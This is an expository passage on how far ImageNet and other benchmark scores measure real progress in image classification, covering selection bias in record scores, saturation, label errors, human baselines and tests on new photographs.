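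A line that plots the best score to date is biased upward, because it keeps lucky high scores and leaves out unlucky low ones. Suppose ten new programs a year take a test of 1,000 questions, and each has a true accuracy of 80%. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If the chance errors are independent, the expected record is about 82% after one year and 83% after ten.

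| Programs tested | Year | True accuracy (%) | Expected record (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 80 | 81.9 |
| 20 | 2 | 80 | 82.4 |
| 50 | 5 | 80 | 82.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 80 | 83.2 |

When equally good programs are tested one after another, luck alone can make the line of record scores rise quickly and then level off, as it does when a benchmark nears saturation. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the best score among a hundred programs with a true accuracy of 91% would be about 0.3 points too high. That is more than the whole gain from 2021 to 2023, though shared luck would make this excess smaller, as with Baidu's entries. The effect is far too small to matter for the contest years.

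Developers can also select their best results before publishing. The 2026 AI Index describes this concern about Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by asking people to vote between their answers. A company that tries several versions privately and submits the best one will tend to rank too high, much as Baidu's extra submissions gave it more chances at a good ImageNet score.

### Beating the record by a little

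Ryan Greenblatt argues in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* that the smoothness of the ImageNet curve comes partly from researchers' habits. Once a new method beats the record, its developers have little reason to keep improving it, so later papers add the rest of the gain in small steps. His example is batch normalisation. Removing it from a modern network would greatly harm performance, but the paper that introduced it lowered the record top-5 error only from 4.94% to 4.82%.

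Greenblatt limits his argument to cases where beating the record by a lot is hard, and he names ResNet as a likely exception. AlexNet seems to be another, since it cut the record error by more than a third in one step. Stopping just below the old record error was also risky in the contest, because teams knew the previous year's winning score but not what their rivals would submit.

The batch normalisation paper came out in 2015 between contests, when everyone knew the score to beat, and gained only 0.12 points. ResNet gained another 1.25 in that year's contest. This fits Greenblatt's argument, although the comparison is rough and ResNet may just have been the better idea.

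Records since the contest have also come in small steps. CoCa made about 1% fewer errors than CoAtNet-7, and BASIC-L with Lion made about 1% fewer than CoCa, whereas every contest winner from 2011 on made at least 9% fewer than the previous winner. But there may also have been less left to gain. One reply to Greenblatt points out that new technologies tend to advance in jumps and mature ones in small steps, which would explain both AlexNet and the later records without incentives.

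Even if Greenblatt is right, researchers' habits can spread out only some gains, so a smooth curve is poor evidence that the next important idea will produce a small gain.

### Measuring saturation

By 2026 many newer benchmarks had become as crowded at the top as ImageNet. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its leading models are too close to tell apart and their scores are near its ceiling. If the models are equally close but far from the ceiling, they call it stagnated, because a new kind of model could still pull ahead. They measure the crowding with an index:

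d = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

index = exp(−d²)

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with chance variation, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues class values of at least 0.7 as high or very high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level. Because they use the best score so far in place of the true ceiling, the index cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation.

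The figure of 29 also depends on a technical choice. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test had only the square root of its number of questions, to keep very large tests from dominating. If the five best ImageNet scores run from 90.88% to 91.1%, this method counts the 50,000 photographs as 224 and gives an index of 0.99, or very high saturation. With all 50,000, the index is 0.23, which counts as low. When they used the full number of questions instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category but their order changed little, so their ranking is more reliable than their count.

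They also found that larger tests were less saturated, but the formula partly guarantees this, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. Older benchmarks seemed more likely to be saturated. Of those more than five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those released in the previous two years, but a difference that small could be chance. Hiding the test questions made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks hid theirs.

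The 2026 AI Index reports that the best models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions meant to be very hard for AI. It also reports that their scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025.

### Faulty questions

The same report warns of error rates in widely used benchmarks of up to 42%, its figure for GSM8K. It gives 2% for the mathematics part of MMLU and cites *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025).

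The AI Index seems to have misread the study by Truong and colleagues, taking counts of faulty questions for percentages. Truong and colleagues looked for questions on which models' answers fitted badly with their results on the rest of the test, for example because strong models failed and weak ones passed. They asked experts to check the 50 most suspicious questions from each benchmark. In the worst case, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. The AI Index's chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%, which are impossible as shares of 50 questions. Even the correct percentages would describe only the 50 suspicious questions, not the whole test.

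GSM8K's error rate depends on what counts as an error. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier review that found about 5% of the questions invalid because they were ambiguous or had a wrong answer in the key. When Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 questions themselves, about 30 were faulty, but in 28 of those the problem was the grading software, which on one question accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Other benchmarks may have more faults in the questions themselves. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) cites an estimate that 36% of the items in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, contain errors.

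Errors in even 5% of a benchmark's questions can decide the ranking once the best models get nearly all the others right. After reviewers corrected GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-last place to second.

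## Comparisons with human performance

Many plots of ImageNet scores have a horizontal line at an error rate of about 5%, marked as human performance. That figure comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, who labelled 1,500 test photographs in 2014 and got 5.1% of them wrong. Within six months, research teams at Microsoft and Google had reported lower error rates and announced that their networks had surpassed humans.

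### Where the 5.1% came from

Karpathy worked in the Stanford lab that organised the contest. In *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014), he recalls seeing GoogLeNet's error of 6.7% and wondering how a person would do. A person would not necessarily score 100%, even though people had made the labels, because the labellers had only confirmed or rejected one class at a time. Choosing among 1,000 classes is much harder, especially since many of them are similar breeds of terrier.

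Karpathy built a web page that showed a test photograph beside a searchable list of classes, with 13 training images for each class. The list kept similar classes together, and the labeller clicked on five classes. Karpathy thought about hiring Mechanical Turk workers or students, but even colleagues who knew ImageNet well kept overlooking classes. Some of these colleagues still had error rates of 13–15% after he used GoogLeNet's guesses to cut the list to about 100 classes. He eventually did the labelling himself, practising on 500 validation images and then labelling the 1,500 test images at about one a minute, which took roughly 25 hours. According to Karpathy's website, people jokingly call him the "reference human" for ImageNet.

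A second annotator practised on only 100 images and then labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%, according to Russakovsky and colleagues, who published both annotators' results. Almost half of the mistakes occurred because the annotator overlooked the right class. GoogLeNet had an error of 5.8% on the same 258 images, so the second annotator made about twice as many errors as the network, which the first annotator had beaten. Karpathy later wrote that human accuracy "is not a point" but a curve, since people make fewer mistakes when they put in more effort.

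### Different mistakes

Karpathy misclassified 76 of his 1,500 photographs and GoogLeNet misclassified 102, but only 30 photographs were in both sets of errors. Russakovsky and colleagues sorted most of the mistakes by cause.

| Cause of the mistake | Karpathy | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Not knowing that the class was on the list | 18 | – |
| Too few example images to judge by | 4 | – |
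| Several objects in the photograph | 12 | 24 |
| Very small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter that changed colours or contrast | 0 | 13 |
| Painting, toy, statue or other stylised form | 0 | 6 |

GoogLeNet had trouble with objects such as an ant on a flower stem or a quill in someone's hand. A person who sees a few feathers near a hand can guess that the hand is holding a quill.

Most of Karpathy's mistakes had more to do with knowledge than eyesight. Without the 18 he made because he didn't know the list of categories, his error rate would have been 3.9%. Without the 28 involving similar breeds or species as well, it would have been 2.0%. He guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might get down to 3%, with 2% as an optimistic limit.

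Russakovsky and colleagues also combined the two annotators' results. For the 204 photographs that both had labelled, they counted a photograph as correct if either person had got it right, which gave an error of 2.4%. But this rule allows up to ten guesses per photograph, and the 2.4% is based on only five misses.

### The first scores below 5.1%

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, February 2015) reported an error of 4.94% and called it the first result to surpass human-level performance on this task. The Microsoft team had modified the rectified linear units used in AlexNet so that each unit multiplied a negative total by a number learned during training, instead of outputting zero. The team also worked out how large the random starting weights should be for signals to pass through many layers without fading or exploding.

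Google reported an error rate of 4.82% the same month. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) described this as "exceeding the accuracy of human raters", though the comparison was with one rater. In May, Wu and colleagues at Baidu made a similar claim for their 4.58%, which they had reached with far more test submissions than the rules allowed.

The leads were small. Microsoft was 0.16 percentage points below 5.1% and Google 0.28, which correspond to about two and four photographs out of 1,500. The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage shows how far luck in the choice of photographs could have moved Karpathy's score:

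standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500) ≈ 0.57 percentage points

A rough 95% confidence interval for Karpathy's error rate extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 4.0% to 6.2%. All three scores from early 2015 fall inside it, so they are not evidence that any of the networks was better than Karpathy. The first winning score below the interval was ResNet's 3.57%, later that year. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which photographs one person labeled. The choice of person appears to matter far more, since the second annotator's error was 12.0%.

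The evidence that Karpathy had beaten GoogLeNet was stronger than the evidence that Kaiming He and colleagues' network had beaten Karpathy. Russakovsky and colleagues compared the error rates of Karpathy and GoogLeNet and found that chance alone would produce a human lead this large about 2.2% of the time. Their test treats the rates as if they came from separate sets of photographs. Karpathy and GoogLeNet labelled the same ones, so a more sensitive test can count only the photographs that one got right and the other got wrong. GoogLeNet alone missed 72 and Karpathy alone missed 46. If they were equally good, a split at least that favourable to Karpathy would happen only about 1% of the time. He and colleagues compared their network's score on all 100,000 test photographs with Karpathy's score on 1,500, so their comparison lacks this added sensitivity.

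The comparisons also set six networks against one person. The 4.94% error rate came from averaging the six networks' predictions, and the team's best single network had a validation error of 5.71%.

### How quickly networks crossed the human range

If human accuracy is a range, the time programs took to cross it may be more informative than the date they passed one person. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) tries to measure that time. Five people, including friends of the researchers, used Karpathy's web page with little training and no time limit. Their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%.

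AI Impacts took the median as the untrained human level and Karpathy's score as the trained level. AlexNet passed the untrained level in 2012, and networks passed the trained level three years later, in 2015. Reaching the untrained level had taken more than 14 years, counting from LeNet, a convolutional network from 1998. That figure is only a rough guide, because ImageNet did not exist for most of that time and LeNet was built to read handwritten characters.

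The three-year figure also depends on which of the five people represents an untrained human. The contest results can be used to try the other four in that role.

| Untrained level | Accuracy (%) | First winner above it | Years until 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the five | 74 | 2011 | 4 |
| Median | 81 | 2012 | 3 |
| Highest of the five | 89 | 2014 | 1 |

The upper end of the human range is uncertain too. If it is set at Karpathy's guess of 3% error for a group of experts, programs took until 2016, when the winning error was 2.99%, to get there from the median. Any of these choices gives a crossing of a few years at most, which supports the view that, on this task, programs went quickly from worse than a casual labeller to about as good as a practised one. Five volunteers are too few for a more exact figure.

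### A larger comparison in 2020

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tested five people instead of two and changed the scoring. Each person or network gave one guess per photograph, and any correct label counted, so a photograph of a desk with a laptop and a mug on it could have several right answers.

To determine the correct labels, three of the researchers collected the top predictions of 72 networks on 40,683 photographs and judged all 182,597 distinct predictions by hand. About 18% of the original validation photographs had more than one correct label. Ordinary top-1 accuracy understated every network's performance, by a median of 8.9 points, and top-5 accuracy overstated it, by a median of 7.4. The ranking of the networks changed little.

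The five labellers, all co-authors of the paper, trained for about two months. They practised on groups they found difficult, such as terriers, monkeys and stingrays, and wrote a guide to telling similar classes apart. While labelling, they could consult the guide and 100 example images per class, compared with Karpathy's 13. The test mixed 1,000 of the original validation photographs with 1,000 from ImageNetV2, a newer set that four of the paper's authors had collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. The median labeller spent 36 hours on the test.

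The table gives the accuracy of the five people and three networks. FixRes, the best network, was trained on about a billion Instagram images. The last two columns leave out living things.

| | Original photos (%) | New photos (%) | Original, objects only (%) | New, objects only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
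| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

On the original photographs, the best network was about level with the people. Person E beat it by 18 photographs. A difference that large would be fairly unlikely by chance (p = 0.037), but it is less impressive because E was the best of five people. On the new photographs, all five people beat every network in the table. The networks' scores fell by between 5 and 9 points, while no person's score changed by more than one. It seems that practice on ImageNet taught the people to recognise the classes, while part of what the networks had learned worked only on the original photographs.

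All five people also scored 3 to 9 points higher than the networks of early 2015, which had been said to surpass humans. The scoring may partly explain this, since it no longer allowed five guesses. The new labellers had also prepared more thoroughly than Karpathy. The study changed both at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

The labellers were also the study's authors, which is an obvious weakness. Persons A, B and C had already seen the test photographs while judging the networks' guesses. They stayed away from the data for six months before training. D and E had never seen the photographs, and they did at least as well as the best network on both the original and the new set, though D's lead on the original set was only two photographs. The labellers also had to judge their own guesses afterwards, because some were labels that no network had suggested. They did this without access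 to a record of their answers, and the networks' guesses were mixed in. With these precautions, bias can't easily explain the large gap on the new photographs, but it is harder to rule out for the small gap on the original ones.

The pattern of mistakes was much the same as in 2014. All five people missed the same ten photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks missed the same 27 photographs, 19 of which showed objects, including a cup and a nail. The people were most accurate when they answered quickly. They scored between 97.5% and 99.7% on the roughly three-quarters of photographs that took them a minute or less, compared with 96.2% on the old set and 92.3% on the new set for the best network.

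### What readers could believe in 2015

Kaiming He and colleagues warned that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general. Their system could identify a coucal (a kind of bird) and a komondor (a breed of dog), which few people can, but it missed 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights. They added that on everyday categories, such as those in PASCAL VOC, programs still made mistakes that a person would easily avoid.

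*The History Began from AlexNet* calls ResNet's 3.57% error rate "better than human error for this task at 5%" without mentioning that the 5% came from one person.

In 2015 it was reasonable to believe that the best networks could sort web photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes about as well as a person who had practised for hours, and much better than one who had not. This was a large practical advance for anyone with a million such photographs to sort, because a person working at Karpathy's pace would need about eight years to do it full-time. But the scores were not good evidence that networks recognised ordinary objects as reliably as people do, or that they would be as accurate on photographs from another source.

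## Tests on new images, corrected labels and other tasks

By 2018, researchers had been tuning programs on the same 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs for six years. Several groups tested programs on new photographs, corrected the old labels, or moved the programs to other tasks to find out how much of the gain was test-set overfitting, meaning improvement only on the validation photographs.

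### New photographs, old recipe

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built the newer test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the steps used to make the original. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures uploaded in about the same years as ImageNet's. Mechanical Turk workers then picked the pictures that showed a given class from grids of 48. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The grids also included some of the original validation pictures, so the team could choose new pictures with a similar spread of selection frequencies. ImageNetV2 has ten pictures for each of the 1,000 classes.

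The team ran dozens of existing programs on both sets. The table gives the top-1 accuracy of six of them. NASNet-A and PNASNet are 2018 networks designed partly by automated search.

| Program | Original photos (%) | New photos (%) | Fall (points) | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 65 → 65 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 → 44 |
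| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 → 1 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |

Most programs lost between 11 and 14 points. The best program's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. Chance cannot explain drops this large, because with 10,000 photographs it would rarely move a score by more than one point.

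Overfitting looks like the obvious explanation, but it predicts a different pattern. The later programs came out of more rounds of tuning on the same photographs, so they should have lost the most, and a plot of new accuracy against old should flatten towards the right. Recht and colleagues found a nearly straight line instead:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the original photographs corresponded to a gain of about 1.11 points on the new ones (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.19). On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes, the corresponding gain was 1.69 points. The ranking of models barely changed on either benchmark.

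This rules out the worst case, in which later programs improved only on the test photographs. PNASNet beat AlexNet by 28 points on photographs that nobody could have used to tune it. But Recht and colleagues point out that some overfitting could have lowered every program's score by about the same amount, without changing the ranking or the slope.

### What harder photographs do to a ranking

Recht and colleagues suggest that the new photographs were slightly harder, and they give a simple model of how that could preserve the ranking. Each program has a skill s. The difficulty of the photographs in a test set follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The program's accuracy is then

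accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose two programs have skills of 0.5 and 1.0 and all the photographs are equally difficult, so σ is zero. With μ = 0, the programs score 69% and 84%. Raising μ to 0.4 lowers these to 54% and 73%. The order stays the same, and the better program loses less.

In this example the slope of new accuracy against old is 1.24, although neither program has overfitted. Harder photographs would therefore produce a slope above 1 by themselves, which could hide a little overfitting. The slope also depends on the scale. From AlexNet to PNASNet, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the original photographs and 28.2 on the new ones. But the error rate fell by a factor of 2.5 on the original photographs and only 2.0 on the new ones, so a plot of log error would show less progress on the new set. The preserved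 ranking is better evidence than the slope because it is the same on every scale.

Six years of tuning did surprisingly little damage, and Recht and colleagues offer two explanations. The first comes from the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, who showed that people can safely reuse a test set many times if they take only limited information from it. Researchers may do this without meaning to, since they mostly ignore small differences and build on methods that clearly beat the record. The second is that nearly all the programs were networks trained in similar ways on the same photographs, so researchers had little chance of finding one that suited the test photographs by accident. Recht and colleagues had little evidence to favour either explanation.

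### A bias in choosing the photographs

The programs' scores depended heavily on how Recht and colleagues chose among their Flickr candidates. On the ten photographs per class that workers had picked most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. It was 3.2 points lower on photographs that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 11.8 points lower on photographs matched to the original selection frequencies. The team had checked the labels in all three sets by hand.

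Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching was biased. They compare it to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If every coin is flipped ten times, a few of the fair ones will come up heads each time. Those coins look rigged, but they will land tails about half the time from then on. Similarly, some mediocre Flickr photographs got a high selection frequency because the ten workers who saw them happened to be generous. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their photographs, so fewer of those had a high selection frequency by chance.

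In a simplified version of the problem, the matched set mixes photographs like ImageNet's with ones like the unfiltered Flickr candidates. The unfiltered share is k/(n + k), where n is the number of workers per photograph and k depends on how much the photographs vary. With k = 4, the unfiltered share is 29% for ten workers and 9% for forty.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph in both sets to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how the networks would have scored if the two sets had been equally easy for workers to recognise. The average fall in score shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5. The slope for the networks they tested shrank from 1.13 to 1.01, give or take 0.09.

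After this correction, results on the new photographs no longer show that later networks lost less accuracy than earlier ones, but they don't show that they lost more either. The remaining 3.6-point drop could come from overfitting, another difference between the sets, or a bias the correction missed. The networks still look less reliable than people, because Shankar and colleagues' labellers scored about the same on both sets.

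### Chairs on their sides

ImageNetV2 has the same classes as ImageNet and the same regularities in how objects are photographed. In pictures that people share, for example, a chair is usually upright, seen from the front and in a room where chairs belong. To avoid these regularities, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid nearly 6,000 people to take new photographs at home for *ObjectNet*. The team randomly assigned a room, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations for each photograph, and a box on the phone's screen showed how to line up the object. They discarded about half of the pictures and kept 50,000, in 313 classes of household object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

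On the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, six networks from AlexNet to PNASNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet's photographs than on ImageNet's. ResNet-152 got 29% right with its first guess. In a preliminary test, seven people got about 95% right. The networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between the two scores did not appear to be narrowing by 2018.

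To test whether unfamiliar phone pictures explained part of this, the team retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet photographs. Eight photographs per class raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 per class raised it only to 50%. Earlier researchers had gained about 37 points on eleven other datasets with eight examples per class.

The contribution of each change is less clear. Barbu and colleagues report gaps of 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between camera angles. But they ranked the conditions separately for each class before averaging. A class has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room, so chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 13 to 15 points between its best and worst rooms. The evidence that rooms matter is therefore weak, though this doesn't affect the overall fall of 40 to 45 points.

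ObjectNet deliberately differs from ImageNet, so the drop in accuracy shows how much the networks relied on objects appearing in their usual positions and surroundings, rather than test-set overfitting. A trend plot of ImageNet scores could not have revealed this reliance, because ImageNet's training and test photographs tended to show objects in the same positions and surroundings.

### New labels for the old photographs

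Another way to test the gains is to keep the photographs and correct the labels, as *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) did for the validation set. ImageNet's original workers had judged one class at a time, so some of their labels look wrong beside the alternatives. One image labeled "quill" shows a feather boa, and one labeled "passenger car" shows a school bus. Some classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are impossible to tell apart.

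Beyer and colleagues used six varied networks to generate possible labels for each photograph. If all six networks' predictions matched the original label, the team kept it. Five raters judged each of the other 24,889 photographs, comparing up to eight labels side by side. The team ended up with 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs and dropped 3,163 that had no clear label. A network's top prediction counts as correct if it matches any of the photograph's labels.

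| Program | Original labels (%) | New labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.4 | 62.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 82.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2 | 84.8 |
| NASNet-A | 82.6 | 87.6 |
| BiT-L | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| Noisy Student | 88.4 | 90.6 |
| The original labels themselves | 100 | 90.0 |

Accuracy rose by about 22 points from AlexNet to ResNet-152 with either set of labels. From ResNet-152 to Noisy Student, one of the best networks of 2020, it rose by 10.1 points with the original labels and only 5.8 with the new ones. Beyer and colleagues fitted separate lines to the less accurate and more accurate halves of their networks. Each additional point of accuracy with the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points with the new labels in the less accurate half and 0.51 in the more accurate half.

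Scores on the new labels might rise more slowly just because they are closer to 100%, so a fairer comparison counts halvings of the error rate. From AlexNet to ResNet-152, the error with the new labels halved 1.28 times for every halving with the original labels. From ResNet-152 to Noisy Student, it halved 0.76 times. By this measure too, the later gains on the original labels carried over less to the new ones.

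Beyer and colleagues suspected that the best networks had learned the labellers' habits. Most photographs of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A program that named one of the correct objects at random would match the original "desktop computer" label about 30% of the time, but Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time. The training and evaluation photographs came from the same searches and were labelled by the same kind of workers, so a network could learn which object the label would name. This was not new in 2020. VGG-16, a 2014 design, matched the same label 60% of the time.

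Much of the late progress was real, however. Raters who reviewed the networks' remaining "mistakes" found fewer clear errors in the more accurate networks. The new labels may also be biased. BiT-L was one of the six networks that suggested labels, which may have helped it match Noisy Student.

### How many labels are wrong?

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for label errors in ten popular benchmarks. For ImageNet, they used a ResNet-50 network's predictions to flag 5,440 validation photographs as possibly mislabeled, then asked five workers to check each one. In 2,916 cases, or 5.8% of the whole validation set, fewer than three workers agreed with the original label. Experts then checked a sample of flagged and unflagged photographs, spending about a minute on each. They found problems in 16% of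 the unflagged ones, which raised the estimated error rate for the whole set to nearly 20%.

About half of that 20% are photographs for which the original label and another one are both right. Excluding these leaves roughly 9% with a wrong label. That is close to the 10% that Beyer and colleagues' labels imply, although the two groups used very different methods.

The most complete check so far is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026). Seven trained people relabelled all 50,000 photographs and drew a box around each object. They worked on groups of related classes, such as similar animals, and could see suggestions from several networks. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. Of all the photographs, 8.3% belonged in a different class and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

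A third of the photographs had more than one valid label, compared with 15% in Beyer and colleagues' labels. The share with more than one label depends on how hard people look. The labellers first tried to mark every object, but some objects covered only a few dozen pixels, and the results varied with each person's patience. They later marked only objects that a viewer notices immediately.

All these figures are far above the 0.3% of wrong labels that the contest's organisers found in their hand check. Much of the difference is probably due to how each check defined a wrong label, since a label can seem acceptable until it is compared with a better one. For example, ImageNet labels one photograph of a sidewinder as a Saharan horned viper, and non-experts can barely tell the two species apart. Volkov and colleagues confirmed the species by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in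 Utah.

### Do better networks repeat the mistakes?

Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of the 34 networks that Northcutt and colleagues tested. But the ranking almost reversed on the 1,428 photographs for which workers agreed on a different label. NASNet fell from first place to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small network, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks are better at learning the patterns in wrong labels. They estimate that ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 overall if the share of photographs with corrected labels rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

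The way the team chose these photographs may have caused part of the reversal. They had used ResNet-50 to find suspicious labels, and a photograph entered this group only if workers agreed with the alternative label suggested by ResNet-50's predictions. This favours ResNet-50 and similar networks, and ResNet-50 came second. The same thing happened on CIFAR-10, where the team used a VGG network to flag photographs and a small VGG network did especially well.

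Volkov and colleagues' labels avoid this problem because people checked every photograph. The following scores leave out the 1,886 photographs with no valid class. GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose chatbot that accepts pictures, and SigLIP2-g was trained to match pictures to captions. The other three models were trained to predict labels.

| Program | Original labels (%) | New labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
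| GPT-5.4 | 72.5 | 77.6 |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7 | 89.0 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8 | 90.5 |
| EVA-02 | 91.3 | 91.4 |

The better a program scored with the original labels, the less it gained from the corrected ones. EVA-02's lead over EfficientNetV2 shrank by about a quarter, from 4.3 points to 3.2, and its lead over GPT-5.4 shrank by a similar share.

The published figures also give a minimum for how often EVA-02 repeated a wrong label. It matched the original label on about 43,940 photographs. At most 42,570 of those labels were right, so at least 1,370 were wrong, about a third of the 4,150 photographs that belonged to a different class. Some of these matches are probably ordinary confusions, since a network can mistake a sidewinder for a viper for the same reason a person does. But a program that recognised objects well would have failed to match most of these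 wrong labels. The last few points of ImageNet accuracy therefore partly measure agreement with labelling errors.

Volkov and colleagues extended their check to the newer test sets, using photographs on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g gave the same answer. This shared answer differed from the corrected labels 4.7% of the time on ImageNet, and from the set's own labels 11.2% of the time on ImageNetV2. They attribute the excess to wrong labels and estimate that there are at least 436 in ImageNetV2 and, by the same method, at least 436 among the ObjectNet photographs they used. The wrong labels in ImageNetV2 would be enough to explain the 3.6 points that remained after Engstrom and colleagues' correction. But the estimate assumes that the two programs are equally likely to share a mistake on both sets. ImageNetV2's photographs are harder for networks, so some of the shared answers were probably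 wrong and the labels right.

### From ImageNet to other tasks

Many people take a network trained on ImageNet's photographs and retrain it on their own images for a different task, which usually takes far fewer examples than training from scratch. In a 2019 study, Simon Kornblith, Jonathon Shlens and Quoc Le tested whether networks with higher ImageNet scores also do better after this retraining. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the study compared 16 networks on tasks such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and that the networks ranked in almost the same order as on ImageNet.

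In a later, less encouraging study, *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested networks on six datasets collected to solve practical problems, including pictures from satellites and from camera traps, which photograph passing wildlife automatically. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 57% to 83%, roughly the span from AlexNet to the best networks of 2018. On several of the datasets, a higher ImageNet score did not reliably bring better results.

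Both findings can be true because the datasets differ. Researchers often build benchmarks from web photographs, in which someone has pointed a camera at an object and centred it. Features that help to separate ImageNet's classes are likely to help there too. A satellite picture has no upright position and no main object, so getting better at telling terriers apart may be of little use. On some of the practical tasks, Fang and colleagues improved the results with data augmentation even though better network designs had not helped, so those tasks were not too easy to show a difference.

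Someone choosing a network for holiday photographs could trust the ImageNet ranking, but to monitor crops from space they would need to test the candidates on their own satellite images.

### Starting again with different data

A network trained on ImageNet and then adapted to a new task carries over anything peculiar to ImageNet. Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt avoided this with a dataset called ImageNot. In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt describes it as noisy web material that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, Salaudeen and Hardt trained six leading methods of the ImageNet years from scratch on ImageNot. The methods ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, with similar gains from one to the next.

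If the order on ImageNot were random, six methods would match the ImageNet order only once in 720 tries. Matching the order is somewhat easier than this suggests, because the six methods were major advances and some had scores that were far apart. The comparison is weak evidence of whether a lead of half a point would carry over to another dataset.

Tuning on ImageNet shaped the networks' designs as well as their weights, so a design might have suited ImageNet's classes and photographs in particular. ImageNot tests this possibility, which ImageNetV2 could not do. The ImageNot result makes it unlikely for the major design advances. Residual connections, for example, seem to be a better way to train a network on pictures in general.

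### When is a better score better image classification?

Freiesleben and Zezulka's argument has three steps, leading from the test photographs to image classification in general. They compare it to a bridge, which fails if any one of its spans fails. The next table lists the conditions for each step and the evidence for each condition.

| Step | Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| To similar photographs | The test photographs had no influence on the program | False after years of tuning, but ImageNetV2 shows little harm to the ranking |
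| | They are independent draws from one source | Impossible to test directly; small changes in selection moved scores by 14 points |
| | There are enough of them | True for overall scores |
| To other benchmarks | Results hold on other data and tasks | The ranking mostly does, except on some practical tasks; the percentages do not |
| | Results hold under other ways of scoring | The ranking mostly does; late gains shrink with corrected labels |
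| To image classification in general | The task covers what matters | Partly; it has many classes but asks for one name per picture |
| | The photographs represent the classes | Poorly for unusual positions and surroundings, as ObjectNet shows |
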